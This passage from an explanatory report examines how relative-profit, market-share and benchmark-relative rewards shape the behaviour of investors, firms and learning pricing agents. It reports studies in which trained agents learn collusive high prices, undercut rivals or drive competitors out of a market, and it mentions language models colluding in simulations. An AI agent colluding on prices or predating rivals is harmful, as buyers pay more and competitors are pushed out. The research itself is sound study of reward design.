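and the last term is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises this expected reward makes the same choices as it would under absolute profit, and the subtraction only makes its score less noisy. The competitors' average profit doesn't have this property, because it falls when a rival loses money.

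Evans, Gómez and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of benchmark for fund managers in *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers*. A pure benchmark is a market index such as the S&P 500, which they treat as an external standard. A peer benchmark is the average return of funds with a similar aim, so it includes the results of competing managers' effort and trades.

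Whether an index is fixed depends on the environment. Neagu and colleagues, for example, measured their trading agents against the asset's own price growth. If an agent trains on recorded prices, its orders can't change that reference. But in a simulated market where orders move prices, an agent that held only cash could raise its score by driving the price down, at the expense of everyone who held the asset. Similarly, an index of ten simulated firms is a peer average if the competing agents run those firms.

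One way to set a reference that the agents can't affect is to run a standard policy in a separate copy of the environment, with the same weather and potential customers. Each ice-cream seller's reference would then rise in hot summers and fall in cold ones, and a broken freezer at B's stall would not raise A's score. This doesn't remove luck that comes from the other agents' behaviour, because the copy doesn't include that behaviour.

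### Holding the benchmark plus a bet

A fixed reference does change an agent's choices if the reward also penalises variation. For example, employers commonly limit how far fund managers may deviate from a benchmark index. The usual measure is tracking error, the standard deviation of the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's. A fund that copies its benchmark exactly has a tracking error of zero, however volatile the benchmark is.

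Evans and colleagues describe the standard theoretical result that a manager paid relative to a benchmark first replicates the benchmark and then adds a bet. The size of the bet depends on expected returns, how the available assets move together and the manager's tolerance for risk.

For example, suppose a stock index is expected to return 6 percentage points more than cash and has a standard deviation of 20%. An investor with a moderate dislike of risk might put half their money in the index and half in cash, which gives a standard deviation of 10%. If the same investor were scored on the gap between their return and the index's, the safe choice would be to hold 100% in the index, and holding only cash would give a tracking error of 20%. The same tolerance for risk would then lead them to add another 50% in the index with borrowed money. Their tracking error would be 10%, the same as their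 standard deviation before, but their standard deviation would now be 30%.

The two kinds of risk are related by

Var(R_P) = Var(R_B) + TE² + 2 Cov(R_B, R_P − R_B),

where R_P is the fund's return, R_B is the benchmark's and TE is the tracking error. With an index at 20% and a tracking error of 4%, total volatility can be anywhere from 16% to 24%. It is lowest if the manager's bets fully offset the index's movements and highest if they simply amplify them.

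In 1992 Richard Roll worked out which portfolios have the smallest tracking error for each expected return. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) describes these portfolios as the ordinary efficient frontier (the lowest total risk for each expected return) shifted sideways until it passes through the benchmark. If the benchmark carries more risk than its return requires, every portfolio on Roll's frontier carries the same amount of unnecessary variance, and a manager who follows the benchmark closely has no reason to remove it.

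This kind of scoring can also make leverage look like skill. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, points out that part of the value such managers add could come from borrowing to hold more of the benchmark. In the example, holding 120% of the index adds 1.2 points of expected return at a tracking error of 4%. That gives an information ratio (extra return divided by tracking error) of 0.3, a measure investors often use to judge managers. The manager achieved this without choosing any shares, and total volatility rose to 24%.

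Jorion prefers controlling total risk to controlling tracking error, but recommends that investors who keep a tracking-error limit also cap total volatility. The cap reduces expected return only slightly when the tracking-error limit is tight or the benchmark is inefficient. The two limits can conflict, as Lucchetti and colleagues show for a closely related pair of limits. For instance, when the index's volatility is 20%, no portfolio has both a tracking error below 4% and a total volatility below 15%.

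Real fund managers do seem to manage their gap to the benchmark more than their total return. Chen and Pennacchi (2009), in *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund's Choice of Risk?*, examined more than 6,000 equity funds between 1962 and 2006. As a fund's performance declined, the volatility of its tracking error tended to rise, but the volatility of its returns did not. The pattern was more common among managers with longer tenures. A manager who is behind can make tracking error more volatile without making returns more volatile by swapping some shares for others that are just as volatile, or even by moving into cash. Studies of mid-year risk-taking that measured only total volatility would therefore have missed some of it. Anyone testing an agent with a benchmark-relative reward should record how much its gap to the benchmark varies, as well as how much its profit varies.

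### When competitors are each other's benchmark

A manager measured against an outside index can copy it once and stop. But when investors are measured against each other, each one's extra bet changes the benchmark for all the others. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017) calculated the resulting equilibrium in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*.

In the simplest case, identical investors divide their money between cash and one stock that is available to all of them. Each investor's score is X − θX̄, where X is the investor's final wealth, X̄ is the average for the whole group and θ is the weight on the comparison. At θ = 0 only the investor's own wealth counts, and at θ = 1 only the gap does. An investor who makes no comparison puts

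p₀ = δμ/σ²

dollars in the stock, where δ is the investor's tolerance for risk, μ is the stock's expected return above cash and σ² is its variance. An investor who does make the comparison starts from a share θ of the group's average position, p̄, and adds the same bet:

p = p₀ + θp̄.

Since the investors are identical, they all end up with the same position, so p̄ = p and

p = p₀/(1 − θ).

Suppose p₀ is 100 and θ is 0.5. If everyone begins with 100 in the stock, each investor then wants 150. Once they all hold 150, each wants 175, and the positions approach 200. With θ = 0.9 they go from 100 to 190 to 271 and eventually approach 1,000. With θ = 1 they rise by 100 each time and never settle. (The formula for relative profit with two such investors is the same, with β in place of θ.)

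None of this puts any investor ahead, because all their positions are equal. If the stock falls by 30%, each investor loses 30 when θ = 0 and 300 when θ = 0.9. Each investor's score falls by 30 in both cases, since 300 − 0.9 × 300 = 30. Raising θ from 0 to 0.9 therefore makes the investors risk ten times as much money, although the risk to their scores is unchanged.

Comparing investors with an outside portfolio has a much smaller effect. If that portfolio always held 100 in the stock, each investor would hold 100 + 100θ, which is never more than 200. The choice of reference matters little when θ is low, but at θ = 0.9 each investor would hold 190 with a fixed reference and 1,000 when investors are compared with each other.

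Risks that investors don't share limit the escalation. Lacker and Zariphopoulou also consider a large group in which each investor trades a different stock. Each stock's returns have a variance of σ² from common events and ν² from events specific to that stock. Each investor then holds δμ/((1 − θ)σ² + ν²). The table gives positions as multiples of what the investor would hold without comparison to others.

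| Weight θ on the group average | All luck shared | Half the variance shared | No luck shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | no finite value | 2 | 1 |

This complicates the shared-luck argument. Subtracting a peer average removes the most noise when competitors share most of their luck, but that is also when comparing them with each other inflates their positions the most. A benchmark from outside the group avoids the problem if it is exposed to the same luck.

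Mixing agents with different rewards also limits the escalation, which requires most of the group to care about the comparison. In the single-stock case, if one of ten investors has θ = 1 and the other nine have θ = 0, the first holds 2.1 times the ordinary position and the others hold the ordinary amount.

The model rests on strong assumptions. Investors have exponential utility, so their willingness to risk a given number of dollars doesn't change as they get richer. They can borrow without limit, and their buying doesn't move the stock's price. Each investor chooses a position at the start, keeps it, and responds optimally to everyone else's choice (a Nash equilibrium). Lacker and Zariphopoulou leave open whether there are other equilibria in which positions change over time. In a real market, lenders and rising prices would limit the size of positions, so the result for θ = 1 is best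 read as a prediction that investors will increase their positions until they reach a limit.

The result also depends on investors disliking risk. An agent that maximises only average profit would already take the largest position it could in any stock with a positive expected return, so comparing it with others would not change its behaviour. The formula matters for agents whose reward penalises variance or flattens at high wealth, features that designers may add to make them cautious.

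Scoring ratios instead of differences removes the explosion. Lacker and Zariphopoulou analyse investors with power utility, who judge risks as a fraction of their wealth and divide that wealth by a power θ of the group's geometric average. An equilibrium then always exists. For identical investors in a single stock, the ordinary position is multiplied by

1/(1 + θ(δ − 1)),

where δ now measures tolerance for proportional risks. At θ = 1, cautious investors with δ = 0.5 double their position and bold ones with δ = 2 halve it. Both end up with the growth-optimal portfolio, which was also the core of Bell and Cover's best strategy for finishing ahead of one opponent. Investors with logarithmic utility (δ = 1) hold that portfolio already, so the comparison doesn't affect them.

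A designer who must compare agents with each other can therefore avoid runaway positions by comparing the logarithms of their wealth instead of dollar amounts. But the reward still rises when a rival loses money, so agents still have a reason to harm each other. The result also doesn't carry over directly to market share, which depends on the ordinary average instead of the geometric one. Lacker and Zariphopoulou note that the problem is much harder to solve with the ordinary average.

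### How common relative pay is

The previous section said that about 79% of managers have performance-based pay. Ma, Tang and Gomez (2018) describe the data behind that figure in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*. They collected the pay disclosures of more than 4,500 US funds from 2006 to 2011 and found that almost all the managers received a variable bonus. Funds measured performance over periods ranging from one quarter to ten years, averaging three years. About half the funds also linked the bonus to the management company's profit, while only 19.6% mentioned the amount of money in the fund.

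Among funds that disclosed figures for these bonuses, about 70% reported a maximum at least equal to base salary, and 35% reported a maximum of more than twice base salary.

Evans and colleagues found that, in a sample of 1,043 US equity funds from 2006 to 2012, 29% judged managers only against a market index, 21% only against a peer benchmark and 50% against both. So in about 71% of these funds, the manager's pay depended at least partly on competitors' results.

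Companies also compare their executives with those at other firms. Ivars writes that a significant share of managers' performance pay is explicitly tied to relative or market-based measures. Bizjak and co-authors compared market-based and peer-based benchmarks in the awards of US chief executives in 2022. Economists have long puzzled over why relative performance pay isn't more common, given the shared-luck argument. Ivars suggests this pay may cost too much to implement in some markets, or firms may earn more from contracts that soften competition between them.

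Whether managers are judged against an index or a peer average seems to affect how they invest. Evans and colleagues found that managers with peer benchmarks had higher tracking error and held portfolios that differed more from the index. Before fees, they also beat the benchmark in their fund's prospectus by 0.78 percentage points a year more than managers with index benchmarks did. Evans and colleagues argue that a manager can cancel out the incentive by copying an index, but can't copy rivals' private research and so has to work harder to keep up.

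That explanation is plausible, but fund companies choose their own benchmarks. The companies that chose peer benchmarks had more sophisticated investors who reacted more strongly to performance, so those companies may also have hired better managers. Ma and colleagues found little difference in later performance between funds with different pay arrangements, although they compared broader categories, such as funds with and without performance pay. Neither study tests the escalation in Lacker and Zariphopoulou's model, which concerns how much of a shared risk everyone takes, not how far managers differ from an index.

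Evans and colleagues also found that fund companies that promote cooperation among their own managers were more likely to use pure benchmarks, as one would expect if peer benchmarks make managers more competitive. But a fund manager has few ways to reduce another fund's return. The wide use of peer benchmarks in this industry is therefore little evidence of how they would work for sellers, who can undercut each other's prices or buy up each other's supplies.

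## Prices and output when firms or algorithms pursue relative profit or market share

A seller can reduce a rival's profit by producing more, because the extra output lowers the price that every seller gets. How much more it produces for this purpose depends on how much its reward rises when the rival's profit falls.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price in dollars is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Firm i therefore earns

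πᵢ = (90 − qᵢ − qⱼ)qᵢ,

where qᵢ is its own output and qⱼ is its rival's. If its reward is relative profit, πᵢ − βπⱼ, its best output is

qᵢ = (90 − (1 − β)qⱼ)/2.

When both firms have the same β, each makes 90/(3 − β) units. The last column of the table gives the buyers' gain, which is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| β | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
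|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (joint profit) | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |
| 0 (absolute profit) | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 2,592 |
| 1 (pure difference) | 45 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 |

At β = −1, each firm values its rival's profit as much as its own, and the two charge the monopoly price. The row for β = 0 is the textbook Cournot equilibrium. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) states that each firm's output in this equilibrium is a third of the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the unit cost.

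Suppose both firms make 30 units and one of them considers making 31. The price would fall from 40 to 39, so its own profit would fall from 900 to 899 and its rival's from 900 to 870. A firm maximizing absolute profit wouldn't make the extra unit. With β = 0.5, the firm counts the rival's loss of 30 as a gain of 15, so it makes the unit. With β = 1, both firms keep expanding until the price equals the unit cost and neither makes a profit.

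The result is different when only one firm has a relative reward. A firm with β = 1 makes 45 units whatever its rival does, because the rival's output drops out of its formula. A rival with β = 0 then does best by making 22.5. The price is 32.50, and the firms earn 1,012.50 and 506.25. The first firm earns more than the 900 it would have earned by pursuing absolute profit, because its rival cuts back.

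### Owners who hire an aggressive agent

An owner who cares only about profit may gain by hiring a manager, or training an agent, that pursues something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. *Moral Geometry* (2026) credits Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) with showing that firms can gain an advantage by committing to distorted incentives for their managers. Sklivas published a similar analysis in 1987. In an abstract that Sokol posted for Competition Policy International, Dimitry Rtischev argues more generally that competition itself gives profit-seeking firms a reason to commit to a goal other than profit.

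The advantage depends on commitment, because a rival that suspects the owner will quietly switch the agent back to absolute profit has no reason to cut its output. The advantage also disappears when both owners reward relative profit. If both set β = 1, both firms earn nothing, and either owner would do better to return to β = 0 and earn 506.25. If the owners can choose any β, and each knows how the other's agent will respond, both choose β = 1/3 in the symmetric equilibrium. Each firm then earns about 759, which is less than if neither owner had delegated.

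Owners can also add a bonus for sales or market share to a reward for profit. Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn analysed the market-share version in 2007. The table shows outcomes for the market above when both owners use the same kind of reward and each chooses the weight or bonus that is best for itself.

| The agent's reward | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
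| Profit only | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| Relative profit | 33.75 | 32.50 | 759 |
| Profit plus a bonus for market share | 34.8 | 30.39 | 710 |
| Profit plus a bonus per unit sold | 36 | 28 | 648 |

The per-unit bonus costs owners the most because agents who receive it cut their output more when a rival expands. If the rival makes one more unit, an agent with a per-unit bonus makes half a unit less, while an agent with β = 1/3 makes only a third of a unit less. Owners therefore gain more from being aggressive against an agent with a per-unit bonus, so they compete more aggressively.

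Delegation works differently when firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose two firms sell slightly different products at a unit cost of 10, and each sells 100 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units, where pᵢ is its own price and pⱼ is its rival's. If both pursue absolute profit, each charges 40 and earns 1,800. If one instead maximises its own profit minus its rival's (β = 1), it charges 32.50, the rival cuts its price to about 38, and they earn 1,645 and 1,582. The aggressive firm earns more than its rival but 155 less than it did before. Its owner would do best with a β of about −0.26, which gives the rival's profit a small positive weight and raises the owner's profit to 1,808. Whether a competitive agent earns more for its owner therefore depends on how rivals respond.

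A firm can also commit itself through the way its algorithm learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats learning speed as a strategic choice and finds conditions under which firms keep prices high for a long time, although prices eventually fall to the competitive level. In simulations in *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025), the agent that explored for longer earned more because it could still adapt after its rival had settled on fixed behaviour.

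### Copying the higher earner

Agents can come to behave as if they were rewarded for relative performance even when they aren't. In the late 1980s, Mark Schaffer pointed out that the firms most likely to survive competition aren't necessarily those that maximise profit. A firm can give up some of its own profit and still improve its position relative to its rivals if they lose more.

Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms that imitate their most successful competitor, and occasionally experiment, end up at the competitive price in the long run. In the two-firm market, the firm that moved from 30 units to 31 earned a dollar less than before, but it made $899 to its rival's $870. If the rival copies it, both make 31 units, and whichever firm next expands slightly will again earn more than the other. The process stops at 45 units each, the same output as under β = 1. From there, a firm that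 makes 46 units loses $46 while its rival loses $45, and a firm that makes 44 earns $44 while its rival earns $45.

That result requires identical firms. Even a small difference in fixed costs can undermine the proof, because the firm that earns more may then just be the one with lower costs. The title of a later paper, cited in *Evolving Rules* (2025), describes the result as "theoretically fragile but behaviorally robust".

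The same pressure can arise in training. Suppose a designer puts two agents in one market, scores both on absolute profit and replaces the lower earner with a copy of the higher. An agent with β = 1 earns twice as much as an agent with β = 0 when they compete, so the designer always copies it. The designer would also have copied it in the price-setting market, even though its rivalry lowered its own profit there.

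Comparing agents across many markets weakens this effect. Suppose a large population of agents, each with β = 0 or β = 1, meets in random pairs, and those with above-average profits multiply. The relative agents do well while they are rare, but two of them earn nothing when they meet. Their share of the population settles at 2/11, or about 18%. A designer who selects agents by profit should therefore check whether the agents being compared are in the same market or different ones.

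### Market share as the whole reward

A bonus for market share has a limited effect when profit is also part of the reward. If share is the whole reward, a firm gains by raising output as long as its rival sells anything, so only its capacity or its money can limit how much it makes. If the rival makes 30 units, the firm has half the market when it makes 30, 60% when it makes 45 and 70% when it makes 70. At 70 units the price has already fallen to zero, but another unit would still raise the firm's share of output.

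Suppose both firms pursue only market share, and each goes bankrupt if it loses more than 200 in a round. Both expand to about 47 units and sell them at 5.76, well below cost. If one firm can afford to lose 500 and the other only 200, the price falls to 2.80 and the richer firm gets 71% of the market, which is 500/700, its fraction of the total they can afford to lose. Both lose the same amount on each unit, so the firm that can bear larger losses can sell more. Even an agent rewarded only for market share therefore has a reason to build up cash or credit.

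A firm that pursues market share doesn't need reserves to absorb losses when its rival pursues absolute profit. It can make 90 units, which lowers the price to 10 and still covers its costs. The rival then can't make a profit at any output, so it leaves, and the first firm has 100% of the market.

### Profit-seeking algorithms that charged high prices

The calculations so far assume that each agent finds its best response. Learning algorithms don't always find it, and in the best-known experiments, agents trained on absolute profit charged more than the competitive price.

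Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, ran pricing experiments with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Two agents sold similar products, and each chose from 15 prices based on both agents' prices in the previous round. They often chose at random at first, and did so less as training went on. The agents could not send messages and were not instructed to cooperate.

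*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) summarises the published results. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.93. The agents typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from moving from the first price to the second, but took from about 400,000 to several million rounds to settle. Calvano and colleagues also found substantial collusion with three or four firms, though less as the number of firms rose.

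Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to the punishment of price cuts. When they forced one agent to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to the old level. Den Boer and colleagues objected that strategies with no reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same pattern.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined the question with 1,024 newly trained pairs of agents. Prices again settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level. Agents responded to a forced price cut in the familiar pattern, but they also cut their prices after a rival's forced increase, which a firm trying to protect a cartel would have no reason to punish. The threat of punishment was also weak. A single round of undercutting was usually unprofitable, but the best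 possible strategy against each partner's fixed behaviour would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. The high prices seem to have lasted because the agents had not learned how to profit by deviating from them.

The high prices also depended on which agents were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs and stopped further learning, prices fell to only 13% of the way up from the competitive level. In earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, re-matched agents that kept learning recovered part of their lost profit. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested the effect of pairing directly by randomising which agents faced each other, and found that agents learn higher prices when they keep the same partner. Changing partners during training may therefore reduce collusion without rewarding agents for outperforming each other.

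Other algorithms gave different results with the same kind of reward. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that learners based on neural networks settled nearer the competitive price than Q-learning with a table did. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), PPO, a widely used method of this kind, also moved towards the competitive price. But in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), neural-network learners picked up collusive strategies faster than Q-learning did, though only in a subset of runs. (Language models collude in simulated markets too, according to work that *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) surveys.)

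### Replaying the rounds an agent lost

Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, tested what happens when comparison with rivals enters the learning process. The agents used experience replay, which means that they stored past rounds and repeatedly learned from a sample of them. Han kept a running count, for each situation and price, of how often competitors had earned more than the agent. The chance of replaying a stored round was proportional to

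e^(λ × rank),

where rounds with higher counts have a higher rank. A positive λ makes the agent replay the choices that left it behind more often, and Han calls such an agent tolerant of being outperformed. A negative λ makes it replay them less often, which Han interprets as aversion.

Han measured the outcome with a profit ratio:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(joint-maximum profit − competitive profit).

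The ratio is 0 if the agents earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel, but it can also be negative. In the quantity-setting market above, it is 0 when β = 0, −2.24 when β = 0.5 and −8 when β = 1.

The ratio averaged 0.83 with two tolerant agents but was mostly below zero with two averse agents, which means the averse agents mostly charged less than the competitive price. More competitors made high prices harder to sustain.

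| Number of agents | λ | Average profit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

Adding a third agent almost eliminated the extra profit when λ stayed the same. Han restored part of it by making the agents more tolerant, so the last two rows don't show that three or six ordinary learners would collude as much.

The tolerant agents kept their prices high even against partners from other training runs, which ordinary Q-learners did not do. Han attributes this to the tolerant agents repeatedly revisiting rounds in which a competitor had charged less, which led them to explore high prices in more situations. An agent that gives up on a high price after being undercut a few times may never learn what both agents could earn by keeping it.

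When Han replaced the tables with neural networks, agents that sampled past rounds evenly already charged close to the competitive price. Aversion then made little difference, and very negative values of λ often prevented the agents from settling on a price. Tolerance still raised prices, but λ had to be much larger to bring the ratio close to 1.

Han changed which experiences the agents replayed but not their reward. Each agent still estimated its own future profit, so an averse agent here is not an agent with a positive β. The tolerant and averse settings also differ greatly in strength. If ranks run from 1 to 1,000, the size of Han's memory, the tolerant setting of λ = 0.02 makes the highest-ranked round hundreds of millions of times as likely to be replayed as the lowest. The averse setting of −0.002 makes the lowest-ranked round only about seven times as likely to be replayed as the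 highest. The experiment is good evidence that comparison can affect prices through training, but weak evidence about how a relative reward would perform.

### How much weight on rivals would break collusion

Theory suggests that prices would fall if the reward had a higher β. In the market that Han and Calvano and colleagues used, if both agents had the same β and found the one-round equilibrium, the price would be about 1.47 at β = 0, 1.33 at β = 0.5 and 1.25 at β = 1, with profit ratios of 0, −0.55 and −0.88. Prices stay above the unit cost of 1 because the products differ, so some customers still buy from the more expensive seller.

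The lowest price that Calvano and colleagues' agents could choose was about 1.43. Agents with relative rewards would probably have chosen that minimum often, so the experiment would have understated how far they would undercut each other if lower prices were available. Han's agents could choose prices as low as 1.20, which is low enough to avoid this problem.

Agents might also collude despite a relative reward. Suppose the two firms in the quantity-setting market agree to make 22.5 units each, and if either makes more, both return to the one-round equilibrium for good. Under absolute profit, a firm that cheats gains 126.56 in one round and then loses 112.50 in every later one. For any β below 1, cheating doesn't pay if

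γ/(1 − γ) ≥ (3 − β)²/(8(1 − β)),

where γ is the discount factor. The agreement holds if γ is at least 0.53 at β = 0, 0.61 at β = 0.5 and 0.85 at β = 0.9. Calvano and colleagues' agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and agents that patient could sustain the agreement in this market until β reached about 0.97.

A moderate weight β on the rival's profit lowers prices if the agents compete but still allows a cartel. At β = 1 the rewards are zero-sum, so no agreement can benefit both agents. To rule out collusion between two sellers this way, a designer needs β close to 1, which also gives each seller almost the full incentive to harm its rival. With three or more sellers, two could cooperate against the others even at that weight.

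Learners may not follow this theory closely, since many of the collusive pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined weren't in equilibrium. Even a small β might stop learners from discovering high prices. An experiment that varied β between 0 and 1 would test this, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published the code for a suitable market.

### Experiments that change the reward

In recent experiments, Grondin and colleagues changed the reward in another way. They trained a new pricing agent to compete with an established one whose strategy was fixed. When they rewarded the new agent for its own profit, it quickly learned to exploit the established agent. It learned to collude, also quickly, when they gave the rival's market share a positive weight in the new agent's reward. Concern for a rival seems to make collusion easier, as one would expect from the row for β = −1, but the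 experiments didn't test rivalry or cases where both agents have the new reward.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to prevent collusion without comparing profits. Their method, CURB, subtracts a penalty from each agent's profit:

reward = own profit − λ × TV.

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and TV measures how differently the agent behaves after its rival cooperates and after its rival defects. TV is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both cases and 1 if it never makes the same choice in both. The penalty applies to an agent that retaliates but not to one that always charges the competitive price.

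CURB substantially reduced collusion both when agents set prices and when they set quantities. For a given pattern of behaviour, a rival's loss does not increase the reward, so CURB avoids the main danger of relative profit. But it may also discourage legitimate reactions, such as lowering a price to keep customers after a rival lowers its own. It is less clear why CURB worked. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that punishment sustains the high prices, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute. CURB also includes a second component that steers learning towards the competitive outcome, and this may explain part of the reduction in collusion.

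Rewarding an agent for revenue can lead to more undercutting than its designers want. In *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, Zhu and Chang (2026) trained an agent to run one of two simulated hotels and rewarded it for revenue per room. The other hotel followed fixed rules. In the first test, the agent always charged the lowest price, 100, and filled 98% of its rooms. With more exploration, it still filled about 95% at an average price of about 109. It earned about 104 per available room, slightly less than the 107 or 108 that the other hotel typically earned by selling fewer rooms at higher prices. Someone looking only at revenue would have missed how differently the two hotels behaved.

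A penalty for undercutting improved the results but was hard to tune. Zhu and Chang did better with a penalty for leaving the range of prices the other hotel would probably charge in similar circumstances. The agent then charged 140 on average, filled 77% of its rooms and earned 108 per available room, almost exactly matching its competitor. This ended the undercutting, but guests paid about 30% more than under the earlier policy. If every seller in a market had this reward, they might keep each other's prices high without trying to collude.

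### Driving a rival out

Relative rewards can greatly benefit buyers. In the quantity-setting market, moving both firms from β = 0 to β = 1 cuts the price from 40 to 10 and raises the buyers' gain from 1,800 to 4,050, an increase larger than the firms' combined loss. But it leaves the firms with nothing to pay their fixed costs. If each had to pay 200 a round in rent, both would lose money until one closed. The survivor would keep making 45 units and sell them at 55.

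Rewarding relative profit also makes it more attractive to remove a competitor by other means, such as buying up its supplies. A firm that became a monopolist would earn 2,025. This would raise its reward by 1,125 under absolute profit and by the full 2,025 under β = 1, so the relative reward would justify spending almost twice as much to remove the rival.

Agents trained on absolute profit can learn to drive rivals out in some markets. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, trained three sellers in a four-round market where a low price attracts customers who stay for later rounds, and a seller with too few customers has to leave. The agents couldn't price below their own costs. When one had much lower costs than the others, it gave up profit in the early rounds by charging little more than cost. In one example, it pushed out a competitor by the third round, and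 the two remaining sellers then raised their prices. With a larger cost advantage, it eliminated both competitors. Buyers sometimes still gained overall, because the early price cuts outweighed the later increases.

In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) simulated an economy with 100 firms selling consumer goods and trained up to 20 of them on profit, with a penalty for bankruptcy. The trained firms learned three strategies, depending on how strong the competition was. One was to cut prices below the market to eliminate competitors and gain share. Total output always rose with the number of trained firms, though the economy became less stable under some strategies.

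A profit-seeking agent has a reason to try to drive out a competitor only if it expects to recover the money it gives up in doing so. In Pieroth and colleagues' market, all three sellers stayed when their costs were similar. An agent rewarded only for market share would gain from a competitor's exit even if it never made the money back.

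## Whether people and firms harm rivals at their own cost

In experiments, many people give up profit to hurt a competitor even when no reward for coming out ahead encourages them to do so.

### Choosing the less profitable price

In *Competitor Orientation*, Armstrong and Collopy (1996) asked 1,016 business students, almost all of whom had held full-time jobs, to make business decisions. In the basic version, the students set the price of a new product for an imaginary firm, Big Guys. All of them saw how much the firm would earn over five years at a low price and at a high one. Some also saw what its main competitor would earn. The table gives profits in millions of dollars.

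| What participants saw | Low price: own profit, rival's profit | High price: own profit, rival's profit | Chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 40, not shown | 80, not shown | 14% |
| "Harm" version | 40, −100 | 80, 40 | 34% |
| "Beat" version | 40, 20 | 80, 160 | 60% |

In both the harm and beat versions, the low price costs Big Guys 40 and its competitor 140. Someone who values a rival's lost dollar at more than 29 cents should therefore choose the low price in either version. Big Guys comes first at either price in the harm version but only at the low price in the beat version, so the higher figure for the beat version suggests that participants also cared about rank. Other variants don't support this. When the forecasts covered 20 years, 45% chose the low price in the harm version and 30% in the beat version. Across all variants, about 40% of participants chose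 the less profitable option in the harm versions and 43% in the beat versions.

Some participants may have hoped to weaken the competitor now and earn more later. To test this, Armstrong and Collopy asked participants to promote one of two managers who had already earned the profits in the table, in similar regions where all the competitors were still in business. In the harm version, 40% promoted the manager with the lower profit, as did 51% in the beat version. These results count against the hope of later profits as an explanation. However, promoting a manager costs the firm nothing, and participants may have taken profit relative to a competitor as a sign of skill.

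Participants' written reasons suggest that rivalry influenced their choices. Of the 107 who mentioned competitors, 83% had chosen the less profitable option, and one wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." But the profits were imaginary, so participants lost no money by choosing that option.

Armstrong and Collopy also review older experiments with simple games, including one that Scodel and colleagues ran in 1959. Two players each chose black or red. If both chose black, each earned 3 points. If they chose different colours, the player who chose red earned 3 points and the other earned 1. If both chose red, neither earned anything. Choosing red therefore reduced the other player's points and never earned a player more than choosing black. Yet in 20 of 22 pairs, the players both chose red more often than they both chose black.

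In a 1967 experiment, Messick and Thorngate paid players according to their points. Two players who both chose black earned 8 each, and two who both chose red earned 5 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose red earned 2 and the other earned 1. About a third of choices were red when players saw only their own earnings. When they also saw the other player's earnings, most chose red, and by the last 20 rounds almost 90% of their choices were red. Showing the comparison therefore reduced both players' earnings. Rivalry was only part of the reason, because red is also the more profitable choice for anyone who expects the other player to choose it more than 60% of the time.

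### What people are told to pursue and what they can see

A few experiments changed the participants' goal, which is closer to changing a reward. Morton Deutsch had pairs of participants run trucking companies that shared a road. Both companies earned less when he told the participants to beat their opponent than when he told them to do the best they could for themselves.

*Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2007) describes a similar result from a pricing simulation that Keil and co-authors ran with 54 employees of multinational companies. Participants told to maximise profit earned more than those told only to "do the best you can". The second group, left to choose their own goal, tried to gain market share by pricing aggressively.

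Information about rivals can have a similar effect even if the goal stays the same. In a simulated market for health plans, Abramson and co-authors told participants to maximise profit and counted the result towards their course grade. Participants set lower prices when they could see competitors' profits, and lower still when they could also see market shares. The instructions were the same and only the information differed, though the lower prices alone don't prove that participants wanted to hurt rivals, since ordinary competition lowers prices too. A designer who trains agents on absolute profit might therefore want to know whether showing them their rivals' results changes their behaviour.

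### Market share as a management goal

Many companies set market share targets. When Jack Welch ran General Electric, he wanted it to be first or second in every market. Armstrong and Collopy surveyed 72 managers at seminars in the United States, Argentina and Chile, and half agreed that their firm's main purpose was to be better than its competitors. Managers may prefer a share target because it is hard to forecast profits or to tell how close a firm is to the most it could earn.

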